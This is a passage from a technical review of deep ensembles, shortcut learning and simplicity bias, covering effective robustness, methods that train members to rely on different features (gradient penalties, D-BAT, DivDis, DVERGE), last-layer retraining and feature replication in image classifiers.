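Suppose the accuracies of single networks on ordinary and shifted pictures fall on a straight line, where networks that score 70% on ordinary pictures score 58% on shifted ones, and networks that score 80% score 69%. The line predicts that a model with 74% on ordinary pictures will score 62.4% on shifted ones. If an ensemble that averages several of the 70% networks gets exactly these scores, it has gained 4.4 points on shifted pictures, but its effective robustness is zero because the line predicts the whole gain. If it scores 74% on ordinary pictures and 65% on shifted ones, its effective robustness is 2.6 points.

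In 2022, Abe and colleagues drew such lines using 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks of 32 architectures and 78 existing ImageNet networks. They also made vanilla ensembles by training ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each from several seeds. Their shifted datasets included CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 (new pictures collected by the original procedures), CINIC-10 (ImageNet pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes) and artificially distorted copies of the test sets.

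The ensembles, including those that mixed four different architectures, stayed on the line for accuracy, the Brier score and log loss. On ImageNetV2 the evidence is very strong, because a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in error both among single networks and among ensembles. On CINIC-10 it explained 85–88%, so the scatter could hide a small amount of effective robustness. Under the heaviest artificial distortions, single networks no longer followed a clear line, but ensembles still overlapped with them. The one exception was a common measure of calibration error, by which ensembles did somewhat better than expected on CIFAR-10.1 but mostly not on the other datasets.

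Ensembles gain accuracy on shifted pictures, but by about as much as their higher ordinary accuracy predicts. If pooling different cues gave special protection against these shifts, the ensembles should have been above the line. Shah and colleagues' suggestion could still explain the gain in ordinary accuracy, with accuracy on shifted pictures rising as a result. None of these datasets deliberately puts a shortcut in conflict with a stable feature, so the results don't carry over to cases like the dog on the lawn.

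Abe and colleagues also measured how much members disagree, which bears on whether they use different features. If one member relied on grass and another on fur, they would give confident but contradictory answers for the brown dog on the lawn. Members would then disagree more on shifted pictures than their individual uncertainty would suggest. The researchers compared ordinary and shifted pictures on which members were equally unsure on average, and found nearly the same amount of disagreement on both, with a few exceptions such as one architecture under the heaviest noise. Confident contradictions therefore seem no more common on these shifted pictures than on ordinary ones, although new photographs of the same classes may seldom separate grass from cows.

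### Four small networks or one large one

If an ensemble behaves like a more accurate single network, a larger network might replace it. Abe and colleagues compared four averaged ResNet-18s with one WideResNet-18-4, which has more units in each layer. The ensemble scored 94.26% on CIFAR-10 and 86.10% on CIFAR-10.1, and the wide network scored 94.28% and 86.26%.

They also measured how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on a single ResNet-18, image by image, using the Brier score. The improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, so the two models mostly helped on the same images.

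Some of that correlation is expected because both improvements are measured against the same ResNet-18. Where that network did badly, almost any other model will look like an improvement. If the scores of all three models varied equally and each pair was equally correlated, the improvements would have a correlation of 0.5 whatever features the models used. Abe and colleagues controlled for this by making the same comparison between two ensembles and between two large single networks of similar accuracy. They found that the ensemble and the wide network were about as alike as two models of the same type, with no significant difference.

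A larger single network doesn't always match an ensemble. The doubled network of Ovadia and colleagues and the jointly trained sum of Allen-Zhu and Li both performed worse than an ensemble. Abe and colleagues chose a large network that matched their ensemble, and they note that finding one isn't always easy. Still, one match is enough to show that the gain isn't unique to ensembles.

Matching accuracies between an ensemble and a single wide network don't show where the gain comes from, because three explanations would produce them. The wide network might pool several simple cues, as Shah and colleagues suppose an ensemble does. Both might learn more about shape than a small network does, or both might use the same features as the small network with less random error.

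### Nobody seems to have measured an ensemble's reliance on shape

A direct test would compare how much a vanilla ensemble and its individual members rely on shape or texture. No published study up to 2026 appears to have done this for photographs. Li and colleagues came closest when they tested an ensemble on pictures with the texture replaced, but they had trained its members to differ.

Accuracy can't substitute for measuring shape bias, because studies have found conflicting relationships between the two. Across 624 ImageNet models, *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) found that more accurate models tended to have a higher shape bias, with a correlation of 0.45. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) found a strong negative correlation in a different set of models. That set included networks trained to resist adversarial changes,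 whose unusually high shape bias may explain part of the conflict.

An ensemble's robustness doesn't show how much it relies on shape. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) reports that networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on pictures with altered style but worse on pictures with added noise. An ensemble that copes better with noise than its members may therefore rely on shape more than they do, less, or to the same degree.

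The experiment would need only some trained networks and a set of cue-conflict images, but the result would take some care to interpret. Suppose five members each follow shape on 20 of 100 images and texture on the other 80, always with the same confidence. If they all follow shape on the same 20 images, the ensemble's shape bias is also 20%. If each follows shape on a different 20, texture wins by four to one on every image, and the ensemble's shape bias is zero. An ensemble could thus appear to ignore shape even though every member uses it. The images can also mislead, because the supposed texture sometimes contains outlines from its source picture, as examples in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* show. Suppressing one cue at a time, as Burgert and colleagues did with single networks, would avoid setting the cues against each other.

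### When encouraging disagreement hurts

If random seeds give too little variety, one remedy is to reward members for disagreeing. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on 574 ensembles, usually with four members each. They trained the members together and added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised disagreement, which they measured in four ways.

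The effect of rewarding disagreement depended on the size of the member networks. It improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Of 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18s scored 71.5%, compared with 71.1% under a moderate reward for disagreement and 70.2% under a strong one. Penalising disagreement did little harm to ensembles of large networks, and 74% of 149 did as well as before or better. Results on CIFAR-10.1 followed the same pattern, so the reward didn't make the ensembles more robust to that shift either.

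The explanation is that large networks are confident and right on most pictures, so they can disagree substantially only if some become less confident in the right answer. Suppose four members each give "cow" a probability of 0.97 for a picture of a cow. If one drops to 0.6, the average falls to about 0.88, with no benefit. Disagreement can help on a difficult picture. If there are two classes and four members each give the right one a probability of 0.45, the ensemble is wrong. It becomes right if one member moves to 0.9 and the others to 0.4, which raises the average to 0.525.

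A reward for disagreement would therefore have to act only on pictures that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, and those can't be identified in advance during training. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test pictures on which disagreement had increased the most. The reward harms small networks less because they make fewer confident, correct predictions that it could change. As expected from this explanation, large networks that predicted a number instead of a class could benefit from the reward, since one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

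Abe and colleagues also assembled more than 1,000 ensembles from networks trained separately, without a reward for variety. Among ensembles with equally good members, those that mixed architectures usually did slightly better than those that repeated one. But the best ensembles had the strongest members, and strong members made very similar predictions. Replacing members with better ones improved an ensemble more than choosing members that differed.

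These experiments changed or measured how much members' predictions differ, but not which features the members use. Two members may both recognise a cow, one by the grass around it and the other by its outline. Rewarding disagreement pushes one of them towards a wrong answer, although the ensemble needs both to reach the right answer using different features.

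## 2021–2026: Training members to rely on different features

Some researchers tried to make members use different features without pushing any of them towards wrong answers. Their methods train every member to fit the training pictures, but also require the members to differ in how their outputs would change if the input changed, or in how they classify unlabelled pictures. Several of the papers also report an ordinary ensemble's results on the same task, which provide a fairly direct test of Shah and colleagues' suggestion.

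### Penalising similar gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained up to 96 classifiers side by side and compared their input gradients. A classifier's input gradient lists how much its top score would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For two classifiers g₁ and g₂ and an input h, the penalty is the dot product of the two gradients:

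δ(h) = ∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h)

The full training loss is

(sum of the classifiers' ordinary losses) + λ · (sum of δ over all pairs of classifiers and all training examples)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the input has just two numbers, one for a digit and one for a photograph, and either predicts the label. Two classifiers that use only the digit both have the gradient (1, 0), and the penalty is 1. If one of them switches to the photograph, its gradient becomes (0, 1) and the penalty drops to 0, while both still fit the training data.

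Teney and colleagues extended the 2020 pictures, which joined a digit and a photograph, to four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a small photograph. In training, each tile alone identified the class. In each of four tests, one tile still matched the label and the other three were random, so a network that relied on one of those three would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier in each group.

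| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with only that tile informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 seeds, no penalty | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 classifiers with penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 classifiers with penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 classifiers with penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

The experiment was run five times, and all 160 ordinary networks relied on the digit. Teney and colleagues report results for the best member, not the average, but an average of networks that all rely on the digit will rely on it too. This is good evidence that changing the seed does not make networks learn the harder features when an easy one predicts the label perfectly. It is weaker evidence about noisy cues such as colour, because these networks had no errors left to correct by learning a second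 tile.

Two classifiers can avoid the penalty while relying on the same tile, because classifiers that rely on different pixels of the same digit also have a dot product of zero. When Teney and colleagues trained the classifiers one after another, each new one used a different pixel of the digit, and none switched to another tile. Training them all together worked better.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, later doubled the height and width of the four-tile pictures, and 16 classifiers trained with the penalty fell back to about 50% on the three harder tiles. This may be because bigger pictures have more digit pixels to divide among the classifiers. The penalty also failed when the classifiers shared most of their weights.

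### Disagreeing about unlabelled pictures

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed a method called D-BAT that needs a second set of pictures, without labels, in which the features occur in new combinations. The first network trains in the ordinary way. The second minimises

(loss on the labelled pictures) + α · (agreement with the first network on the unlabelled pictures)

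where α sets how much agreement costs. With two classes, cow and camel, the agreement on one picture is

A = −log[p₁(cow) · p₂(camel) + p₁(camel) · p₂(cow)]

The bracket is the chance that the two networks would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

Suppose all the cows in the training photos stand on grass and all the camels on sand, and the first network has learned to use the background. Given an unlabelled photo of a cow on sand, it assigns "cow" a probability of 0.05. If the second network also uses the background and assigns 0.05, the bracket is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and A is 2.35. If the second network instead uses the animal's outline and assigns 0.95, the bracket is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and A is 0.10. Both versions of the second network fit the training photos equally well, so training favours the outline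 because it makes the second term smaller. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a similar result for two features that each take two values.

On the original digit-and-photograph pictures, with the digit now random, an ordinary network scored 50.0%. The better D-BAT network scored 73.3% when the unlabelled pictures came from the same source as the test, and 58.0% when the unlabelled photographs showed other subjects, such as frogs and cats, instead of the cars and trucks in the task.

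Lee and colleagues objected to training members merely to disagree, because a classifier that always gives the opposite answer to another still uses the same feature. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several final layers, called heads. It minimises the mutual information between the heads' answers on unlabelled pictures, which measures how much knowing one head's answer helps predict another's. Suppose cows and camels stand on grass and sand in all four combinations equally often. A head that uses the background and a head that uses the animal's outline then agree on half the photos, and knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other, so the mutual information is zero. It is one bit for two background heads, and also for a background head and its exact opposite. A further term in the loss keeps each head's mix of answers close to the expected proportions, so that a head can't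 call every unlabelled animal a cow.

The two methods therefore require different unlabelled data. If every unlabelled cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, background and outline always give opposite answers. D-BAT works well here, but the answers' mutual information is a full bit, so DivDis penalises the pair of heads it is meant to find. If half the unlabelled photos instead show the usual cows on grass and camels on sand, the two answers are independent, as DivDis requires, but D-BAT pushes the second network to contradict correct answers.

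Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, proved this for a simple case and confirmed it on the digit-and-photograph pictures. D-BAT did best when the shortcut was always wrong in the unlabelled data, and DivDis did best when it was right half the time. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the data moved away from these proportions. People with only unlabelled photos often won't know how often the shortcut is right.

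Pagliardini and colleagues mention another way this training can fail. If the unlabelled photos are easy to tell apart from the training photos, for example because they were taken at night, the second network can rely on the background in daytime photos and reverse its answers for night photos. It then disagrees with the first network without having learned anything about outlines.

### How ordinary ensembles did on these tests

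Lee and colleagues made a stricter version of Waterbirds by removing the 240 training pictures in which the background contradicts the bird. Two ordinary networks, averaged, scored 34.8% on the worst combination of bird and background, and DivDis scored 82.4%. Perhaps one of the ordinary networks was good and the average hid it? Lee and colleagues checked this by using a few labelled test pictures to pick the better one, and the score was still only 36.0%. (Two networks with the gradient penalty scored 33.4%, though Teney and colleagues had generally used many more than two.)

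DivDis also used unlabelled pictures with mixed backgrounds, which the ordinary networks lacked, so the 48-point gap doesn't measure the effect of variety alone. The ordinary networks scored well above the 0% that a classifier using only the background would get, so they probably didn't ignore the bird entirely, although they usually followed the background.

The next table covers shifts that are less artificial. The first three rows come from Pagliardini and colleagues, who trained two networks with and without D-BAT. Their single-network scores are for the network that did better on validation data. The last two rows come from Teney and colleagues, who trained 64 classifiers with and without the gradient penalty. Their single-network scores are for a typical classifier.

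| Dataset and shift | Ordinary, single | Ordinary, averaged | Diversified, single | Diversified, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: misleading backgrounds | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| Office-Home: objects in a new visual style | 50.4% | 52.0% | 51.1% | 52.7% |
| Camelyon17: tissue slides from a new hospital | 80.3% | 80.9% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| BAR: familiar activities in new places | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.4% | 66.1% |
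| PACS: objects in a new visual style | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.9% | 82.5% |

Ordinary averaging added little on any dataset. Ramé and colleagues would predict a gain when only the style changes and none when a shortcut misleads, and the first two datasets fit this. The last two show the opposite, since averaging helped on BAR, where the backgrounds mislead (the training climbers are on rock and the test climbers on ice), but not on PACS, where only the style changes. These ensembles may understate what averaging can do, because the first three rows average only two networks, and the 64 classifiers were small networks on top of a shared feature extractor.

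It is also unclear how much of the improvement on BAR came from using different features. With the penalty on similar gradients, the best classifier reached 67.1% accuracy. With a penalty on the size of each classifier's gradient, which does nothing to make classifiers differ, the best reached 67.0%. The averages differed more, at 66.1% and 64.5%, so using different features seems to have mattered mainly when the classifiers were combined.

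Lee and colleagues also tested which features independently trained networks use when several are equally easy. Their data had three measurements, each of which predicted the label in training. Every ordinary network used a roughly equal mix of the three, while the DivDis heads each favoured one. Equally simple features therefore do not guarantee that ensemble members will use different ones. In the slab data of Shah and colleagues, by contrast, different seeds had led networks to use different slabs. The reason may be that a single straight boundary can use three linear features at once, whereas each slab needs several boundaries of its own.

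### Removing what the first network used

Morwani and colleagues turned their experiments on frozen features into a method called OrthoP, which needs no unlabelled data. It finds the few directions that account for most of the first network's first-layer weights, trains a second network without those directions, and averages the two networks' scores. On data where the first network provably uses only the single linear feature, the second provably uses only the more complex ones.

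Among datasets of real photographs, deleting the directions reduced the overlap in mistakes most on a two-class version of Imagenette, from 96% to 79%. The second network's decision boundary was also more curved, which suggests it relied on something more complex. But the two networks' scores still had a correlation of 0.91 within each class, so they were far from independent.

Morwani and colleagues then added Gaussian noise, and the OrthoP pair kept its accuracy much better than a pair of independently trained networks. They added the noise to the frozen features rather than the photographs, so the test does not show how the pair would perform on grainy pictures. Averaging can explain the result fairly simply. If both networks rely on the same three directions, noise along those directions shifts both scores in the same way, and averaging cannot cancel it. If they rely on directions at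 right angles to each other, the noise in one is independent of the noise in the other, so r in the variance formula for an average of two drops from 1 to 0 and the variance due to noise halves. This would happen even if the second network's features were no more complex than the first's.

### Giving members different weaknesses

Networks trained from different seeds tend to have the same weaknesses, so an adversarial change designed to fool one often fools the others. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attribute these weaknesses to fragile features, which are patterns that predict the label but can be altered by a barely visible change. They started from an ordinary trained ensemble and tried to make its members' weaknesses differ.

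Take a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat. DVERGE first looks for a slightly altered dog picture z that makes an inner layer f of network 1 respond as it does to the cat. It minimises

‖f(z) − f(cat)‖²

while keeping every pixel of z within a small distance ε of the original. People still see a dog, but network 1 tends to answer "cat". DVERGE then trains the other networks to call this picture a dog, so they have to stop relying on whatever fooled network 1. The networks take turns, and each one trains on pictures made to fool the others.

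In a DVERGE ensemble of three small networks trained on CIFAR-10, only 3–6% of the attacks that fooled one network also fooled another, compared with 60–70% for an earlier method that encouraged the networks to spread their probabilities differently over the wrong classes. DVERGE ensembles also resisted attacks designed on separate, ordinary ensembles better than the alternatives did, and they improved further with five and eight members. Their accuracy stayed quite low when the attacker knew their weights, because each network still had weaknesses of its own. Adding training on adversarial examples helped with this but somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

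This result partly supports the 2020 suggestion. A network can satisfy DVERGE's objective by using a different set of fragile features, without using shape or any other feature that people would recognise. An ensemble can thus gain one kind of robustness by combining different imperfect features. But these ensembles had to be trained specifically for that variety, which ordinary training had not produced.

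### Choosing among the models

If one network classifies by background and another by outline, somebody still has to choose between them. The training data can't guide that choice because both networks fit it perfectly. Teney and colleagues point out that the photographs and labels in BAR could equally be used to train a classifier of places.

Averaging the two networks avoids having to choose between them, but the average can be less accurate than the better network alone. In the table above, averaging the D-BAT networks lowered accuracy by about a point on both Waterbirds and Camelyon17. Jain and colleagues saw a larger drop with their edge and texture networks.

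Teney and colleagues mostly reported the score of whichever classifier did best on the test data, which is the most that any method of choosing could achieve. To check that this choice carries over to other data, they tested the classifier that did best on paintings in PACS on a separate set of photographs. It scored 79.7 at detecting horses and people (where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect), compared with 74.6 for the best of 64 ordinary classifiers.

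To choose a head in DivDis, a person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most. One labelled photo of a cow on sand is enough to rule out a head that relies on the background, and a single label was enough for the digit-and-photograph pictures. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most other experiments. A person can also look at heatmaps of the image regions that influence each head. In one example, the digit mainly influenced one head and the photograph the other, so someone who knew that the photograph was the intended feature could choose without any new labels.

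### Different but useless

These ways of choosing work only if at least one of the models is good, and disagreement doesn't ensure that. Benoit and colleagues prove that for n new pictures in two classes, there can be 2n − 1 models that are each right on at most half the pictures, even though any two of them agree on at most half.

This is easy to check for n = 4. Suppose all four new photos show cows. Three models each call the first photo and one other a cow, with a different other photo for each model, and call the remaining two camels. Three more give exactly the opposite answers, and a seventh calls all four camels. Any two of the seven agree on two photos or none, and each model is right on two photos or none. All seven could still fit the training data, because a large network can combine the right answers on the training photos with almost any answers on new ones.

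In practice, ordinary training usually prevents this because it tends to find fairly simple rules. Pagliardini and colleagues make this point about D-BAT, which they expect to find a good rule among the simplest few, not among all possible rules. These methods therefore still depend on simplicity bias, and they work best when the useful feature is the second or third simplest.

The features near the top of that list depend on the network. Benoit and colleagues tried D-BAT and DivDis with different architectures and kinds of pre-training, and the second-best choice scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best. The best choice also differed between Waterbirds and Office-Home. They then built a task from CIFAR-10 in which changing only the unlabelled pictures reversed the ranking of two architectures. With one set of unlabelled pictures, D-BAT reached 89.2% with a plain fully connected network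 and 56.7% with a ResNet-18. With the other set, the figures were 55.4% and 77.0%.

The activation function can also affect which feature a network relies on. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used learned activation functions to steer a single network towards either the digit or the photograph in the joined pictures. However, its accuracy on photographs stayed below that of a network trained on data in which only the photograph predicted the label.

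Adding more models did not make up for a poor choice of network. On the stricter Waterbirds data, Benoit and colleagues trained two to five D-BAT models with the second-best network, and the best model scored 57.1% regardless of how many they trained. On the four-tile pictures, by contrast, accuracy on the harder tiles rose with the number of classifiers, and Lee and colleagues also did better with four heads than with two. Those pictures contained four separate features, so extra models probably help only while there are useful features left that the training method can find.

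### Larger networks and language models

Most of these experiments used small networks, or small classifiers on top of a frozen one. Yunis used larger networks and compared several ways of diversifying ensemble members against ordinary ensembles, whose members differed only in seed. For images, Yunis fit a linear classifier to the members' features and measured its accuracy on shifted data. Ordinary ensembles did much better than one large network with more parameters. The projection method that had uncovered the photographs in the digit-and-photograph task did not improve on ordinary ensembles, but training the members to differ in which examples they treated as similar did, by a substantial margin.

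With language models, Yunis found no version of the same method that predicted shifted text better than an ordinary ensemble. Rewarding members for different output probabilities made no significant difference either, nor did giving extra weight to words that a model got wrong or to predictions it was confident about. This may be because almost any regularity in a text helps to predict the next word, so ordinary training leaves fewer useful features unused than it does when a single digit gives away the label. Alternatively, there may have been unused features that none of these methods found.

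## 2022–2026: Complex features that networks learn but do not use

A network may make little or no use of shape either because it never learned about it or because it learned about it but gives it little weight in its answer. No way of combining networks can recover shape information that none of them has learned, but if the members have learned it and barely use it, another way of combining them might succeed where averaging fails. The 2020 experiments couldn't distinguish these cases, because a randomisation test detects only features that affect the output.

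In an image classifier, the layers before the final one turn a picture into a list of numbers called the network's representation. In a ResNet-50, this list has 2,048 numbers. The final layer only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. It can therefore put most of its weight on numbers that describe the background, even when the list also describes the bird well.

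### Retraining only the final layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks trained on Waterbirds learn complex features but do not use them. They trained ResNet-50s on versions of the dataset that differed in how often the background matched the bird, then tested them on ordinary pictures and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives the worst-group accuracy.

| Training pictures with a matching background | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
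|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last network's training data contained no birds on the wrong background, and it usually misclassified such birds. With the background removed, it recognised birds about as well as the other networks did. But these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, so much of their knowledge of birds may have come from there.

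Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy is to replace the final layer. They train a network in the ordinary way, freeze everything below the final layer, and train a new final layer on a small set of pictures in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. To use more of the available data, they train the final layer ten times on different balanced subsets and average the weights. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Mean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, since the background is a helpful clue in most pictures. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

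Last-layer retraining seems to help mainly because the pictures used for it are better balanced. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) separately varied the balance of the original training set and the retraining set, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining gave a clear improvement only when its pictures were better balanced than the original ones. This is consistent with the claim that the network had already learned about birds, because a new final layer can only reweight the features that the layers below supply. But retraining does require pictures in which the shortcut fails, or a good substitute for them. Methods that train ensemble members to disagree have a similar requirement.

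Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks on pictures that join a simple half to a harder one, this time without any pre-training. The simple half was a digit, zero or one, and the harder half was another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. When the simple digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks got every picture wrong in at least one group where the two halves conflicted, much as Shah and colleagues would expect. Yet a linear classifier fitted to the representation could recover the second digit or the clothing with high accuracy, though not the vehicles. When the digit was right in 99% of the training pictures instead of all of them, the network learned the vehicle feature too, and it was almost as easy to recover as from a network trained on vehicles alone.

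Decoding results need careful interpretation because a large enough decoder can learn part of the task itself. Yunis decoded the vehicles with 65.1% accuracy from networks that still relied mainly on the digit, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of about four points, for networks that Yunis had forced not to rely on the digit. Yunis warns that both figures are probably inflated because the decoder was nearly as powerful as the original network.

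Retraining the final layer can also show how much unused shape information an ordinary ImageNet network contains. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the final layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures repainted with misleading textures, and its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those pictures gave a shape bias of 81.4%. So the ordinary representation held some shape information that the original final layer did not use, but far less than the architecture could have learned. Retraining the final layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 11 points.

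### Twenty-six units for colour, four for shape

In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022), Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues suggest that final layers neglect useful complex features because networks represent simple features many times and complex ones only once or a few times. They call this the feature replication hypothesis.

Suppose nine units carry the same noisy reading of colour and one unit carries shape. Both features read +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with noise of up to 0.5 in either direction. Addepalli and colleagues assume that training finds the maximum-margin classifier. In this example, that is the classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training cow a score of at least 1 and every camel a score of −1 or less. The hardest cow reads 0.5 on every unit, so the ten weights must add up to at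 least 2. Ten equal weights of 0.2 have a sum of squares of 0.4. Giving colour and shape equal influence would take a weight of 1 on the shape unit and 1/9 on each colour unit, for a sum of 1.11. The maximum-margin classifier therefore uses equal weights, which give colour a total weight of 1.8 and shape only 0.2.

Now take a cow of an unusual colour, which reads −0.5 on colour and a very clear 1.5 on shape. With one unit for each feature, both weights would be 1 and the score would be −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, which is correct. With nine colour units, the score is

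1.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 1.5 = −0.6

and the network calls the cow a camel.

The weakest step is probably the assumption that training reaches the maximum-margin solution. Hill and colleagues found that retrained final layers were still far from it after ten times the usual number of training steps. But the example doesn't depend on this assumption. If all ten weights start at zero, the first training step raises each by the same amount, and nine of them are on colour features.

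To test the hypothesis, Addepalli and colleagues trained a small network to tell the digit 1 from the digit 5. One digit had mostly red backgrounds and the other mostly green, but shape predicted the digit more reliably than colour. They counted a unit as a colour or shape unit if its activity correlated above 0.9 with that feature. Of the 32 units just below the final layer, 26 were colour units and four were shape units. The network scored 99.9% on similar pictures and 59.1% when the colours were random. This is direct evidence that networks replicate features across units, but it comes from one small network with two features.

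The proposed remedy adds a penalty while the final layer trains. A helper function reconstructs the activity of every unit from the class scores alone, and the penalty is the reconstruction error. If the scores depend almost entirely on colour, the helper cannot reconstruct the shape unit's activity. In the theoretical example, the penalty depends on the worst-reconstructed unit, so nine copies of colour count no more than one. The best solution then gives the nine colour units together the same total weight as the shape unit. On the coloured digits, the penalty raised accuracy with random colours from 59.1% to 64.9% without any balanced data.

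In a larger test with ten classes, each image joined a digit to a photograph, and the network processed each half with a separate set of layers. To measure how well a network could classify by the photograph, Addepalli and colleagues replaced the digit's part of the representation with its average.

| Training | Accuracy from the photograph |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.9% |
| New final layer with the penalty | 59.1% |
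| The same, then further training of the lower layers | 68.1% |
| New final layer, trained with the digits scrambled | 65.1% |
| Whole network trained with the digits scrambled | 88.5% |

The last two rows help locate the problem. An ordinary network scores 36.6 points lower than one that had to learn from the photographs, and a better final layer recovers only 13.2 of those points. The rest, about two thirds of the shortfall, therefore lies in the representation. The network used only part of what it had learned about the photographs, but it had also learned them much less well than it could have.

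### Easy features dominate even when both are learned

In these experiments, the simple and complex features could both be used to predict the same label, so the network had little need to learn the complex one fully. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, gave each feature its own output instead. Their networks received 32 binary inputs. The easy output copied one input, and the hard output indicated whether the sum of four others was odd or even. The networks learned both perfectly, so any difference in how they represented the two features couldn't come from failing to learn the hard one.

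They then measured how much of the variation in the representation each feature explained. The easy feature explained more than 50% and the hard one about 5%, according to a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*. The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features earlier, but training on the hard feature first only narrowed it. The rest seems to arise because networks can compute a hard feature in many ways, with different intermediate steps, which spreads the feature over many directions in the representation.

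This bias carries over to new classifiers trained on the finished representations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained such classifiers on a label that both features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied much more on the easy feature when both features were highly predictive, but relied on the two about equally when both were only weakly predictive. This is relevant to Shah and colleagues' suggestion about noisy cues, although their suggestion concerns cases where only the simple cue is noisy.

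The bias varies with the architecture and the task. In pictures of single objects, plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while ResNets represented shape most strongly, even though they learned it last. With three objects in each picture and simpler labels, both kinds of network represented colour and texture most strongly.

It is also hard to tell from their representations whether ensemble members have learned different complex features. In the 2025 follow-up, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained only on easy tasks. Common similarity measures give most weight to the features that vary most, which are usually the easy ones. Two members can therefore look alike because both encode an easy feature such as colour, or look different even though both compute the same complex feature.

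### Joining representations instead of averaging outputs

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, found a way to compare ensemble members without naming their features. They trained several ResNet-50s on ImageNet with different seeds, joined their representations into one vector, and fitted a new linear classifier to it for other tasks, including CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs.

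| | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.58% | 73.23% | 37.91% |
| One network, twice as wide | 93.9 | 77.58% | 72.65% | 37.34% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained as one network | 94 | 75.62% | 74.06% | 41.89% |
| Four trained separately, then joined | 94 | 78.15% | 78.19% | 46.55% |
| Ten trained separately, then joined | 235 | 78.36% | 79.61% | 49.65% |

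Four joined networks beat the wide network of the same total size by only 0.6 points on ImageNet, but by 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 9.2 on iNaturalist. Even a network with 375 million parameters reached only 38.71% on iNaturalist.

Zhang and Bottou reason as follows. Let C(A) be the lowest loss that a linear classifier can reach using representation A. Then A contains information that B lacks if

C(A and B joined) < C(B)

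If two networks had both found the best possible representation for ImageNet, joining them could not lower the loss on ImageNet, but it might still lower the loss on iNaturalist, because features that are interchangeable on one dataset may not be on another. For example, grass and a cow's outline are interchangeable if every cow stands on grass, but not if some stand on sand. The large gains on new tasks are therefore good evidence that networks with different seeds learn different representations, even when they perform about equally well on the original task.

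It is less clear that they learn different features in the ordinary sense. Two noisy measurements of the same feature also satisfy the inequality, because a classifier can combine them to reduce the noise. A longer list of features also gives the classifier more inputs. The four networks trained as one help check whether length explains the gain, since their list is just as long and they scored 4.7 points lower on iNaturalist. But the check is imperfect, because when such networks were trained together, the whole relied almost entirely on one part, and the parts' separate accuracies on ImageNet differed by as much as 73 points. None of these results show whether the additional features are simple or complex.

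Yunis found a similar result when comparing ordinary ensembles with one large network. An ensemble of ten networks scored 29.8% on shifted data, while a single network four times as wide scored 25.1%. Yunis also cites 2025 work by Yang and colleagues, in which the large network still did worse than the ensemble on new data when both used the same amount of computation.

Zhang and Bottou suggest that a single training run finds useful features and then drops them because they add nothing on the training data. They joined five snapshots from one run with a high learning rate. Together, the snapshots learned new classes from one or five examples about as well as five separately trained networks, and much better than the best snapshot alone. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also seemed to remove useful features. It raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%,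 but a linear classifier fitted to the network's representation then scored only 29.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 49.7% without the penalty.

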